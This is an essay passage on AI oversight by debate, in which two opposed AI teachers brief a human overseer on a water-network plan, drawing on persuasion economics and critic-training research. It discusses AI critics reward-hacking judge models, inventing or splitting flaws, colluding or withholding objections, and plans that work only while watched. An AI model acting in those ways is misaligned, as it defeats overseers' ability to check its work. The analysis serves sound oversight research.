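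The developer can choose *c* by comparing how bad the two kinds of mistake are. If a cracked water main is twenty times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound plan, a warning is worth giving whenever the chance of a real flaw exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, and *c* should be 1/20. A higher penalty would discourage the teacher from giving some warnings that the city should hear.

A low penalty only works with a very good checker. If *c* is 1/20 and the checker wrongly confirms just one invented flaw in twenty, the teacher gains reward on average by reporting flaws it doesn't believe exist.

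Real checkers can be far worse than that once a model has trained against them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes models that solved mathematics problems and earned reward whenever a judge model accepted the answer. Late in training, the false-acceptance rate was 47% to 54% for one judge and 76% to 99% for the others. If a checker confirmed invented flaws 76% of the time, the penalty would have to be more than three times the reward for inventing them to lose reward on average. At 99%, it would have to be more than 99 times the reward. These judges assessed answers rather than objections, so the exact rates may not carry over, but rates this high are still worrying.

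A second weakness of rewarding the teacher for each flaw is that it encourages quantity. The teacher can split one fault into six, or report six real but trivial ones. The developer could give larger rewards for serious flaws, but that again raises the question of who decides what is serious.

### Who confirms the flaw?

The overseer needed a teacher because she couldn't recognize certain flaws. If she also confirms those flaws, the teacher is rewarded for convincing her, which is only slightly better than rewarding it when she rejects the plan. If someone else can reliably confirm the flaws before the verdict, the city should probably ask that person to review the plan.

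One solution is to plant known flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to criticise code. They noted that people may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. When the contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, they already knew one bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained on unaltered code were worse, and raters agreed less about critiques of that code.

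The critic caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of those tasks didn't involve code. It is encouraging that a critic trained on known flaws can find flaws that people have missed. But it also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT produces naturally, so catching them is only a rough guide to how well the critic catches natural ones.

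Engineers could do the same with water networks. They could take a sound plan, change it so that one valve closes too fast, and reward the teacher if its lessons lead an overseer to find the flaw. This works because engineers already know that closing a valve too fast can cause water hammer. Nobody can plant a kind of flaw that no human has thought of, and the case for having AI teachers rests largely on such flaws. The developer has to hope that a teacher trained on familiar flaws will also report unfamiliar ones.

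The city could instead run the plan and reward the teacher based on whether the pipes crack. Christiano suggests something similar, with team B helping to design the tests. The outcome is a better check than any person's judgment because persuasion can't change it. But a main may take years to crack, and when it does, the cause could be the plan, the age of the iron or a digger. Some failures are also too serious to wait for. And a plan made by a strategic system might work well only as long as people are checking it, as in Christiano's example of the AI designers.

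Waiting to see how plans turn out also fails to catch an opposing teacher's bad objections, because the city never runs the plans it rejects. A teacher could get plans rejected with nonsense objections and keep a perfect record. The city could partly fix this by trying out a random sample of rejected plans on a small, isolated part of the network. In the earlier example, a sample of 20 of the 450 rejected plans would include about 16 sound ones, which is enough to show that something is badly wrong with the lessons. The city can only do this when a flawed plan can't do much harm at that scale.

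A simulator avoids most of these problems. It can run rejected plans as easily as approved ones, simulate ten years in an afternoon, and flood a city without harming anyone. But it contains only the physics that its programmers put in. If they left out water hammer, the simulator will contradict an opposing teacher's true warning about it, and the teacher will receive the penalty *c*. Repeated penalties would train the teacher to stop mentioning water hammer, and more generally to keep quiet about flaws that people don't know about.

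The same could happen with a human checker who doesn't understand the flaw. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* measures how often the trained model says "I don't know" to questions it answered correctly before training. A developer could similarly keep a list of real flaws that the opposing teacher used to raise and check whether it still raises them.

### Paying for the overseer's accuracy

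Even with a perfect checker, rewarding the opposing teacher for confirmed flaws rewards it for finding flaws, not for teaching the overseer to find them. The teacher could just name the flaw, and the overseer would learn nothing she could use on later plans. To reward teaching, the developer has to measure what she has learned.

Suppose that after the lessons, someone independent of both teachers gives the overseer a set of old pumping schemes whose outcomes are known. She predicts which ones failed, and the more accurate she is, the more the opposing teacher is rewarded. A comparison group of overseers gets only the proposing teacher's lessons, and the difference between the two groups shows what the opposing teacher added. The opposing teacher would get little reward for teaching "change of conditions" in its vague form, since it counts equally against the schemes that worked and the ones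 that didn't. It would get more for teaching her how to tell whether the trials covered peak demand.

The test should contain equal numbers of sound and flawed plans. If 90% were sound, approving everything would score 90%, while the overseer from the rejection example would score only 63%, so the teacher would do better by telling her to approve every plan. With an even split, she would score 75% and approving everything would score 50%.

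A score like this is also noisy. On 40 test cases it has a standard error of seven or eight percentage points, and training a model takes many scores. Developers would probably have to use language models as practice students, and the teacher would then become good at teaching language models. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a debate helped people but not every model, which suggests that teaching people is a different skill.

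This reward still seems the best of the four, though a teacher could get around it. A teacher that can guess which schemes are in the test can teach the overseer to recognize those. More subtly, several concepts may be equally useful on the old schemes but support different verdicts on the new plan. A teacher with some other interest in the verdict could choose among them without lowering its score. Old schemes with known outcomes also predate the AI's unfamiliar methods, so the overseer could judge them very well and still misjudge the new plan.

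Adversarial collaboration, a practice in psychology that shares its name with Christiano's essay, might help the two AI teachers choose tests. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as researchers with clashing models jointly designing studies to test their competing predictions. The teachers could do this before the lessons begin, so that neither could choose its test after seeing the result. If one says that the early failures were calibration and the other says that summer demand will break the scheme, they could agree on a sixth trial on a hot afternoon and each state what they expect to see.

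### Paying for a better plan

A developer might not care who wins the argument as long as the plan improves. In that case, the opposing teacher explains what is wrong with the plan, the planner revises it, and the developer rewards the teacher according to the result. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports good results with this kind of reward. Human evaluators found the resulting critiques accurate and easy to act on, while critiques from a model trained on another model's preferences were often more thorough but vaguer, and occasionally wrong.

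Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a problem that matters more for oversight. They trained a small language model to criticise answers to school mathematics problems, while a second, fixed model revised its answers in response. They tried three ways of paying for the revision:

- When they paid the critic for a correct final answer, or for the change in correctness between the two attempts, it became too conservative. It left right answers alone but didn't fix many wrong ones.
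- When they paid 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one right, it became too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers and failed to stop the second model from spoiling right ones.

In all three cases, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong answers, and worse at judging the other kind. Rewarding improvement therefore produced critics that were too lenient or too harsh, depending on the details of the reward, and none that could reliably tell good work from bad.

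Xi and colleagues' remedy was to reward the critic first for judging correctly whether an answer was right, and then for both judgment and improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 9.02% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 5.70% on others. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both accurate judgment and improvement. But both parts of Xi and colleagues' method require the right answer during training, which is easy to supply for school mathematics but raises the confirming problem again for a water plan.

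Another difficulty is telling whether the teacher caused an improvement. A planner given a second attempt may fix a mistake without help, and a teacher that said "check your assumptions" would be rewarded for it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) acknowledges that checking only the final answer can let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement, and adds a second check on whether the critique was useful guidance. Rewarding improvement also makes a poor first draft valuable. Christiano's rule for repeated rounds is that team A must never earn more because its first plan failed, and he would hire a new team to write the next plan.

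The more basic objection for an overseer is that an improved plan may still be bad. She has to approve or reject the revised version, and if the two AIs did all the revising between themselves, she is no better prepared to judge it than she was before.

### Why two partisans might be cheaper than one neutral teacher

If the best reward is the overseer's accuracy, it isn't obvious why the developer needs an opposing teacher. The developer could instead reward one neutral teacher for that accuracy. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the standard economic reply, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends its model.

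In the water case, there may be evidence for the scheme and evidence against it, and looking for either takes effort. The city extends the scheme if it sees only favourable evidence, scraps it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and carries on testing if it sees both or neither. It can't observe effort or write a contract that depends on the evidence, so it has to pay according to the decision.

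Suppose that each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 25% of the time, and that a single investigator gets a bonus whenever the city extends or scraps the scheme. After she has looked for favourable evidence, a search for unfavourable evidence can win her the bonus if the first search failed, but can only lose it if the first search succeeded. The second search raises her chance of a bonus from 25% to 37.5%, so the bonus has to be worth at least 8 units of effort to justify it. With a bonus of 8, the city pays her an average of 3 for 2 units of effort. If searches succeed half the time or more, the second search doesn't raise her chance at all, and no bonus will persuade her to search on both sides.

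With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the city decides in their favor. If both search, each has an 18.75% chance of winning, so a bonus of about 5.3 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The city then pays 2 on average, which is what the two searches cost.

This result depends on assumptions, some of which fit AI teachers better than others. Developers may not be limited to paying for decisions, since they can measure how much computation a model uses and can sometimes pay for individual findings. That matters less than it might, because *Partisan Advocates* (Chulyoung Kim, 2014) found that partisans still cost less when contracts can depend on the information they provide. It's more troubling that the agents in the model can't forge or conceal evidence, and that the city always reads the evidence correctly, since an overseer who needs lessons doesn't.

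Making effort easier to obtain also doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) compares experts hired by the two sides in a lawsuit with experts appointed by the judge. The two sides will sometimes pay for an expert when the judge would find it too expensive. But for the same amount of advice, the judge decides more accurately with her own experts, because the parties pass on only what helps them.

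Beniers and colleagues add a reason to let the opposing teacher start its search second. When both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright. The employer then has to pay for a draw to keep the second advocate working, and an idle advocate can collect that payment too. If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the employer can set the pay to fit what the first one found, but the decision takes longer. The teachers needn't teach in the order they searched, and probably shouldn't, given how much speaking order affected the human judges of detective stories in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' experiment.

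A developer could try to combine partisan teachers with rewards for accuracy, because the argument for partisans is about searching and the argument for rewarding accuracy is about teaching. The opposing teacher would look only for concepts that count against the plan, but its reward would depend mostly on whether those concepts improved the overseer's score on outside cases. It would then have a reason to say nothing when it had found nothing useful. Nobody seems to have tried this.

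No reward can get the opposing teacher to report a flaw that neither teacher can see. The two teachers might also share an interest in getting the plan approved, or coordinate. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999), a decision maker never gains from consulting two perfectly informed experts if both are biased in the same direction. Battaglini and Bénabou, in *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination*, find that lobbyists who can share information and coordinate are equivalent to a single lobbyist. Christiano worries that team B might hold back its criticism of an idea it wants the employer to accept, and he would make the rewards large enough that both teams care much more about winning. That assumes the employer knows what else they care about. Using models from different developers would probably reduce these risks, though models trained on much the same text may still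 overlook the same things. The city should also keep testing the opposing teacher with planted flaws, because the overseer will learn the same thing whether the teacher found nothing or held back.

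## When rival teachers bring hidden evidence to light

An opposing teacher's job is easiest when the overseer is missing a fact. Suppose the engineers ran a sixth trial of the pumping scheme on a hot afternoon, and the pumps failed. Both teachers have the report. The proposing teacher leaves it out, but the opposing teacher shows it to the overseer because it earns more if she rejects the plan. If the pumps had coped with the heat, the proposing teacher would have shown her the report. She learns the result either way, even if she didn't know there had been a sixth trial.

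Economists have worked on versions of this argument since the 1980s. It needs four premises:

- The teachers hold the relevant evidence between them.
- If one teacher gains by hiding a piece of evidence, the other has it too and gains by revealing it.
- The overseer can check the evidence, so nobody can make up a report.
- She understands the evidence, and she draws the right conclusion when a teacher stays silent.

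### Suspicion as a substitute for a rival

An overseer's suspicion is sometimes enough to bring evidence to light without a rival teacher. Suppose the report grades the hot-weather trial from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the overseer knows that the proposing teacher has the report and can withhold it but not alter it. A teacher with a 5 will show it, so the overseer can infer that a withheld grade is 4 or less. A teacher with a 4 then does better by showing the report than by letting her assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2, so the overseer can conclude that a teacher who withholds the report has a 1.

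In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They considered cases where the decision maker can verify those facts, and found that she may not need competition if she thinks strategically and knows enough about the subject and what each party wants. If she doesn't, competition generally isn't enough to protect her. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking.

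The opposing teacher is an attempt to create that exception. An overseer who has never heard of the sixth trial won't be suspicious when nobody mentions it, so a proposing teacher working alone could hide it from her. With two opposed teachers, one always gains by telling her. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate the 1986 result that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

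### Access to the same evidence

Opposed interests don't help if a teacher can't obtain the evidence its rival is hiding. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient, and each company publishes either full results for its own drug or nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

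If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one publishes, most patients learn that its drug won't work for them, so its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both publish, each sells to 34%. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing, even though both would have sold more if both had published.

This changes if each company can also publish results for the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to reveal less than collusion would, whatever the parties want, only if any one party could supply as much information as all of them together.

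For the water network, this means giving the opposing teacher the trial records, the design files and the simulator. It may also need to know how the proposing teacher arrived at the plan. A second copy of the same model is the most likely to understand that, but also the most likely to share the first one's blind spots. The city may therefore have to choose between an opponent that understands the proposing teacher's reasoning and one that is independent.

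In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) explain why competition tends to help. Each party can always add to what the others have revealed but can never remove any of it. An outcome therefore can't last if some party would prefer the decision maker to know more, because that party will tell her.

The 2011 model assumes that evidence takes no resources to produce, that all parties act at once, and that nobody can drown out the others with useless messages. It also assumes that the decision maker can process everything without effort, so the worst a party can do to her is say nothing. That seems a poor fit for an official who has to get through two courses of lessons before a vote. If the parties take turns, each may keep quiet about something it wants known, because speaking up would provoke the others to reveal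 more. For example, the opposing teacher might not mention the hot afternoon if it expects the proposing teacher to answer with a maintenance log showing a broken sensor.

Wu and Ye (2021), in an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single sender with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender, though not everything, and the receiver earned more.

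### What a single teacher can get past her

Even a perfectly rational overseer can do badly with only one self-interested teacher, and that case is the baseline for judging what an opponent adds. Economists model it as Bayesian persuasion. The sender, here the teacher, commits in advance to a policy for what it will report in each situation. The receiver, here the overseer, knows the policy, updates her beliefs correctly and then acts.

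Suppose a plan has many independent parts, each with a 40% chance of being sound. The overseer passes or fails each part and wants to be right as often as possible. Without help, she fails them all and is right 60% of the time. The AI's goal is to get her to pass as many parts as possible, so it labels all the sound parts and two-thirds of the flawed ones "sound". A part labelled "sound" now has exactly a 50% chance of being sound, so she may as well pass it. The AI's reports therefore raise the share of parts she passes from zero to 80%, but she is still right only 60% of the time.

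Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove that the receiver never gains from such a sender when the parts are independent. When the parts are related, she can gain, but the sender's best policy never closes more than half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one, so she can't do more than 1.5 times as well as she would alone. The paper also gives a six-part case in which she does 39/31 times as well, or about 26% better, so the true limit is between 39/31 and 1.5.

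### When opposite biases cancel

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked when several misaligned AIs could serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned AI. In their model, each AI first commits to a way of conversing, much as a developer fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user sees these commitments, talks to each AI privately over several rounds, updates her beliefs and acts. Each AI's utility depends on her action and the state of the world.

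The main condition concerns what the AIs want. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a* when the true state is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the utility of AI number *i*. The condition holds with error ε if there are non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that, for every action and every state,

| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

The convex-hull condition requires some weighted average of the AIs' utilities to come close to the user's own. The convex hull is the set of all such averages. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each with a utility that rewards good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company that paid for it. If every company has an AI, the favouritism cancels out in the average, leaving only the reward for good treatment.

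In the case of the two teachers, suppose the overseer gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the proposing teacher gets 1 for approval and the opposing teacher gets 1 for rejection. Neither teacher's payoff depends on whether the plan is sound, and neither does any weighted combination of the two. The closest such combination to the overseer's utility is a constant ½, which gives ε = ½.

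The condition can hold if each teacher also gains from a correct verdict. In the next table, each teacher gets 1 when the verdict is correct and 2 when the verdict is the one it prefers.

| | Overseer | Proposing teacher | Opposing teacher | Average of the teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a sound plan | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Approve a flawed plan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reject a sound plan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
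| Reject a flawed plan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both teachers are badly biased. The proposing teacher would rather see a flawed plan approved than rejected, and the opposing teacher would rather see a sound plan rejected than approved. But the average in the last column equals the overseer's utility plus 1, so ε = 0.

Suppose half of all plans are sound and the overseer approves everything. The proposing teacher then scores 2.5 on average and the opposing teacher 0.5. The opposing teacher will reveal the truth about every plan, because doing so raises its average score to 2.

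Only one of the teachers needs to be rewarded for correctness. If the proposing teacher got 2 for approval and nothing for correctness, the two teachers' utilities would add up to the overseer's utility plus 2, so their biases would still cancel. This is another reason to reward the opposing teacher partly for the overseer's accuracy.

The cancelling can be fragile, though. Suppose each teacher gets 100 for its preferred verdict and 1 for a correct one. Exactly opposite biases still cancel. But if the opposing teacher gets 105 for the rejection of a sound plan and 100 for the rejection of a flawed one, no weights will work, because the extra 5 outweighs its reward for a correct verdict. Developers who rely on this condition would need to know their teachers' biases fairly precisely.

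### What the condition guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems. The simplest applies when a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action. In that case, her expected utility in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what she would get with the aligned AI.

To prove the theorem for two teachers, suppose they are in equilibrium. If either one switched to teaching as an aligned AI would, the overseer would reach the right verdict, whichever one switched. Neither teacher gains by switching, because this is an equilibrium, so the switch can't raise the weighted combination of their utilities. That combination matches the overseer's own utility to within ε, so she is already within 2ε of the best she could do. If one teacher wants only approval and the other wants only rejection, 2ε is 1, and the theorem guarantees her nothing.

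The teachers have to respond to each other for this to work. Collina and colleagues show why with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer labels every innocent defendant "innocent", along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share that still leaves the judge willing to acquit. The judge averages 5/3, the same as if she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone. She would average 2 if she knew the truth.

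The lawyers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's, so the convex-hull condition holds, but she still gains nothing. A prosecutor who knew about the defence lawyer's policy would expose the mislabelled defendants. A city that bought two separately trained teachers could have the same problem as this judge, even if the teachers' biases were perfectly opposed.

Another theorem covers a user who is not perfectly rational. She honestly reports her current estimates in each round, and at the end she is more likely, but not certain, to choose a better action. She loses up to 2ε from misalignment, some amount from errors in her estimates, and up to ln(*n*)/λ from imperfect choice, where *n* is the number of actions and λ measures how reliably she picks the better one. With two verdicts and λ = 10, the loss from imperfect choice is at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

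The estimates are the bigger problem. By the formulas behind the theorem, it would take about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee with 95% probability that they are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations might need far fewer than this worst case, but the guarantee gives a city no practical assurance. The theorem also requires the user's information and the AI's to be substitutes, so that knowing one makes the other less useful. A concept and the evidence it explains seem to make each other more useful. The overseer can learn little from the pressure logs without the idea of water hammer, and nothing about this network from the idea without the logs.

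In the remaining theorem, the user tries all the AIs, finds which one helps her most on average, and then talks only to that one. The 2ε guarantee holds here without further assumptions about the information, because any AI can get chosen by offering what an aligned AI would offer. For the city, this would mean testing both teachers on plans with known outcomes and then hiring one. The overseer would have half as much to learn, but she couldn't hear the other teacher's objection to the plan in front of her, and the test plans would have to resemble the later ones.

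### How often real models meet the condition

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person might, and treated its ratings as the user's utility. They then had the same model rate the scenarios under 100 rewordings of its instructions, each representing a slightly misaligned AI. The best weighted combination of the 100, with no negative weights, had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. With real people's average film ratings as the user's utility, the reduction was about 75%. On the films, a simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. In another test, using nine language models and a public opinion survey, combinations of models also matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

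These tests support the idea that a large collection of models can contain a good approximation to someone's values, but they are less informative about two teachers. The theorems require the error to be small for every action in every state. The tests measured average error, and a combination can fit well on average but be badly wrong about a rare flawed plan. The 100 versions also differed only in wording, and none had a stake in the answer.

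If each AI's utility differs from the user's by an independent random error, a simple average across enough AIs should come close to the user's utility. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many AIs are enough. With two verdicts and two states, 254 AIs are enough for 95% confidence that the error is no greater than 0.1. Two teachers are too few to rely on random errors averaging out, so their biases need to oppose each other by design.

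Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for the version of the game where the user picks one AI, using up to six AIs and small tables of utilities. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts and usually did better. Going from one AI to two brought a significant gain in most cases, which is encouraging for a proposal with only two teachers. However, these results were calculated without any actual conversation or human judge. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that such equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and that their user always forms the correct beliefs from what she hears.

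### Teachers that care only about the verdict

The convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary for a good result. One teacher that wants only approval and another that wants only rejection are in a zero-sum game, and Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that "most" zero-sum preferences lead to full revelation. This happens exactly when the teachers' utilities are "globally nonlinear", a technical condition on how their payoffs vary with the overseer's beliefs. When there are only two possible states, such as sound and flawed, it is enough that at least one teacher has nontrivial preferences.

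Suppose the overseer can only approve or reject, and 40% of plans are sound. Either teacher can reveal the truth, in which case she approves exactly 40%, so the proposing teacher never has to accept less than that and the opposing teacher never has to accept more. If the opposing teacher leaves some plans ambiguous, the proposing teacher can label all the sound plans "sound" along with a few flawed ones, few enough that the overseer still believes the label. She then approves any of those flawed plans that the opposing teacher left ambiguous, and approvals rise above 40%. The opposing teacher can prevent this only by leaving nothing ambiguous, and the same reasoning applies to the proposing teacher.

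Collina and colleagues point out that global nonlinearity can't hold when there are more states than actions. It therefore fails here, because a water plan can fail in many ways and the overseer has only two verdicts. That seems to matter little for this plan, since the same reasoning still leads her to the right verdict. But she may not learn what the flaw was, and knowing it would have helped her with the next plan.

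This result seems to contradict the earlier argument that a teacher rewarded for rejections will learn to cast doubt on everything, but the two assume different overseers. A perfectly rational overseer knows that the opposing teacher raises "change of conditions" against every plan, so she ignores it, and the teacher has to find something it could say only about a flawed plan. A real overseer may not know how often the teacher raises it, especially if this is the first plan she has seen. If she doesn't, vague doubt will sway her, and training will reward the teacher for it.

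### Learners that allow for the teacher's motive

A learner who knows what a teacher wants can learn from the teacher's choice of examples as well as from the examples themselves. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, simulated this with machine learners. In each round, a teacher picked one example from a batch of 20. A naive learner treated the example as if it had been picked at random. A teacher-aware learner also considered which examples the teacher had passed over, and adjusted towards whatever would best explain the choice. With a helpful teacher, the aware learner learned much faster, even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had rejected.

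They then had the teacher always pick the least helpful example, though every example was still true. The naive learner barely improved, but a learner that knew about the teacher's motive still learned effectively. So a hostile teacher that can't lie may reveal a good deal through the examples it chooses.

These simulations were small by today's standards, with learners fitting linear models to tasks such as classifying images and finding the rewards on a grid. The adversarial teacher was trying to slow learning down, which is a cruder aim than steering someone towards a verdict. The learner also started with a correct assumption about what kind of teacher it had. When Yuan and colleagues paired a learner that expected a helpful teacher with a teacher that chose at random, being teacher-aware brought no benefit. They think the learner probably inferred too much from the choices. An overseer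 who wrongly suspects an honest proposing teacher could make the same mistake.

The aware learner also saw at least some of the examples that the teacher had left out, whereas an overseer normally sees only the lessons she gets. Showing her what was left out may be the most useful thing an opposing teacher could do about a steered curriculum. When it teaches her "change of conditions", she learns the concept and also sees that the proposing teacher left it out. If she knows that the proposing teacher gains from approval, the omission is informative too, unless that teacher never thought of the concept.

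### When the hidden item is a concept

The incentives are the same if the proposing teacher hides the idea of water hammer instead of a trial report. If the opposing teacher knows the idea, it still gains by bringing it up.

Concepts are much harder to check, because no document can confirm that a concept is a good one. Treating a teacher's silence as a bad sign also mostly stops working. The overseer can demand a report that she knows exists, but she has no list of concepts to compare the lessons with. If she assumed that every missing lesson was bad news, she would be back to blanket doubt and would reject every plan.

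The models of persuasion also start with a receiver who has a complete list of possible states and a probability for each, which she updates when she receives a message. An overseer who has never heard of water hammer has no probability for it. After the lesson she needs one, and she will probably take it from the teacher, since she has no other source.

Even the principle that nobody can take away what a rival has revealed looks doubtful. Learning about calibration periods led the overseer to set aside two failures that were still on the record. A genuine maintenance log showing a broken sensor could also lead her to discount them, and she would be right to do so. But when a concept leads her to discount them, she may be throwing away good evidence because the teacher that gains from approval taught her to read it differently.

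## When rival teachers offer different readings of the same evidence

When the overseer already has the complete record of the five trials, the teachers can compete only over how she interprets it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) develops a theory of this kind of persuasion. Its result on competition is discouraging because opposed persuaders tend to cancel out the effect of the evidence, leaving the decision maker with roughly the beliefs she started with.

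Persuaders in this theory supply what Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a model, a way of reading the data that links it to what the receiver wants to know. They can't hide or alter the data. The receiver can't invent readings, but she can compare the ones she hears with the one she started with. She adopts the one with the best fit, meaning the one that gives the highest probability to the data she has seen. She then updates her beliefs correctly, treating that reading as certain.

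### Fit and movement

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's 2019 working paper of the same title begins with an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth venture. The first two ventures failed and the next three succeeded. The water trials followed the same pattern, so the same numbers apply.

Let θ be the chance that a trial succeeds. Before seeing any results, the overseer thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The fit of a reading is the probability it gives to the record, averaged over all those values:

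fit = ∫ Pr(record | θ, reading) dθ

If one constant success rate governs all five trials, the fit is

∫ (1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%

If the first two trials belong to a calibration period with its own success rate, the fit is

∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8.3%

With this starting belief, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), counting only the trials that are relevant under a given reading. Under the constant-rate reading, three of five relevant trials succeeded, so the chance is 4/7, or 57%. Under the calibration reading, all three relevant trials succeeded, so the chance is 4/5, or 80%. An overseer who picks the reading that best fits the evidence therefore adopts the calibration reading, even if the success rate is actually constant.

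The calibration reading has an unfair advantage because the proposing teacher can choose where to put the break after seeing the results. Of the four possible places, the one after the second trial gives both the best fit and the highest prediction. Even if every controller had a constant success rate, with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, by the same formulas 30% of five-trial records would contain a break that fits better than a constant rate and raises the prediction. An opposing teacher looking for a break that lowers the prediction would find one just as often.

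Persuaders do face a limit, which is that a better-fitting reading can't change the receiver's beliefs as much. Let movement be the largest factor by which a reading multiplies the probability of any state of the world. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, among all the readings that lead to a particular belief,

best possible fit = 1/movement

In their example, an investor thinks 20% of actively managed funds are good and will buy one only if he is at least 50% sure it is good. Persuading him means multiplying his belief by at least 2.5, so no reading that does so can have a fit above 40%. One fund had high returns last year, and his own reading of them has a fit of 35%. A broker can offer a reading that fits slightly better and raise his belief to about 57%. If he had thought only 10% of funds were good, the broker couldn't have persuaded him to buy. High returns would be strong evidence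 of a good fund only if they were about as rare as good funds, and a reading that made them that rare would fit last year's returns worse than his own does.

### What two opposed teachers do to the record

Suppose the overseer will consider any reading, however strange. The proposing teacher could claim that the most reliable controllers always produce this record and that no others ever do. If "the most reliable" means the top 40%, the fit is 40% and the predicted success rate is 80%, the average for that group. The opposing teacher can reply that the record comes only from the bottom 50%. That reading fits better, so the overseer switches to it. The teachers can continue in turn, each offering a reading that fits better than the last.

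| Teacher | Controllers that produce this record | Fit | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Top 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Opposing | Bottom 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Proposing | Top 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Opposing | Bottom 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Either | All of them | 100% | 50% |

The auction ends when one teacher claims that every controller was bound to produce this record, because no reading can fit better. But a record that every controller would produce carries no information about the controller, so the overseer returns to her prior belief, the one she held before seeing any results. In the actual theory the persuaders speak at the same time, but the logic is similar. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one persuader wants a higher estimate, another wants a lower one, and the receiver will entertain any reading, the only equilibrium is her prior belief, which here is 50%.

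The same thing would happen if all five trials had failed or all five had succeeded. The record would no longer help the overseer tell good schemes from bad ones. If she needed to be 70% confident before approving, she would now reject every scheme, which is an extreme case of blanket doubt.

Competing to interpret evidence has nearly the opposite effect of competing to reveal hidden evidence, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate with a trial. Lawyers who compete to reveal facts can lead a juror to the right verdict, but if they compete to interpret those facts, she returns to the verdict she would have given without them. This applies only to evidence that is open to interpretation, so a weak alibi might not affect her verdict, but blood on the defendant's hands still would.

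No engineer would take most of the readings in the table seriously, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam agree that a completely open-minded receiver is unrealistic. They also simulated a more limited contest over a record of 100 coin tosses, in which persuaders could claim only that the most recent tosses were the relevant ones. Opposing persuaders pulled the receiver's estimate part of the way towards 50%.

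Under that restriction, the five water trials wouldn't cancel out. Wherever the opposing teacher puts the break, the prediction is higher than the original 57%, so the overseer accepts the calibration reading and stays at 80%. To change her mind, the opposing teacher needs a reading that she finds believable and that fits the evidence about as well as the other teacher's.

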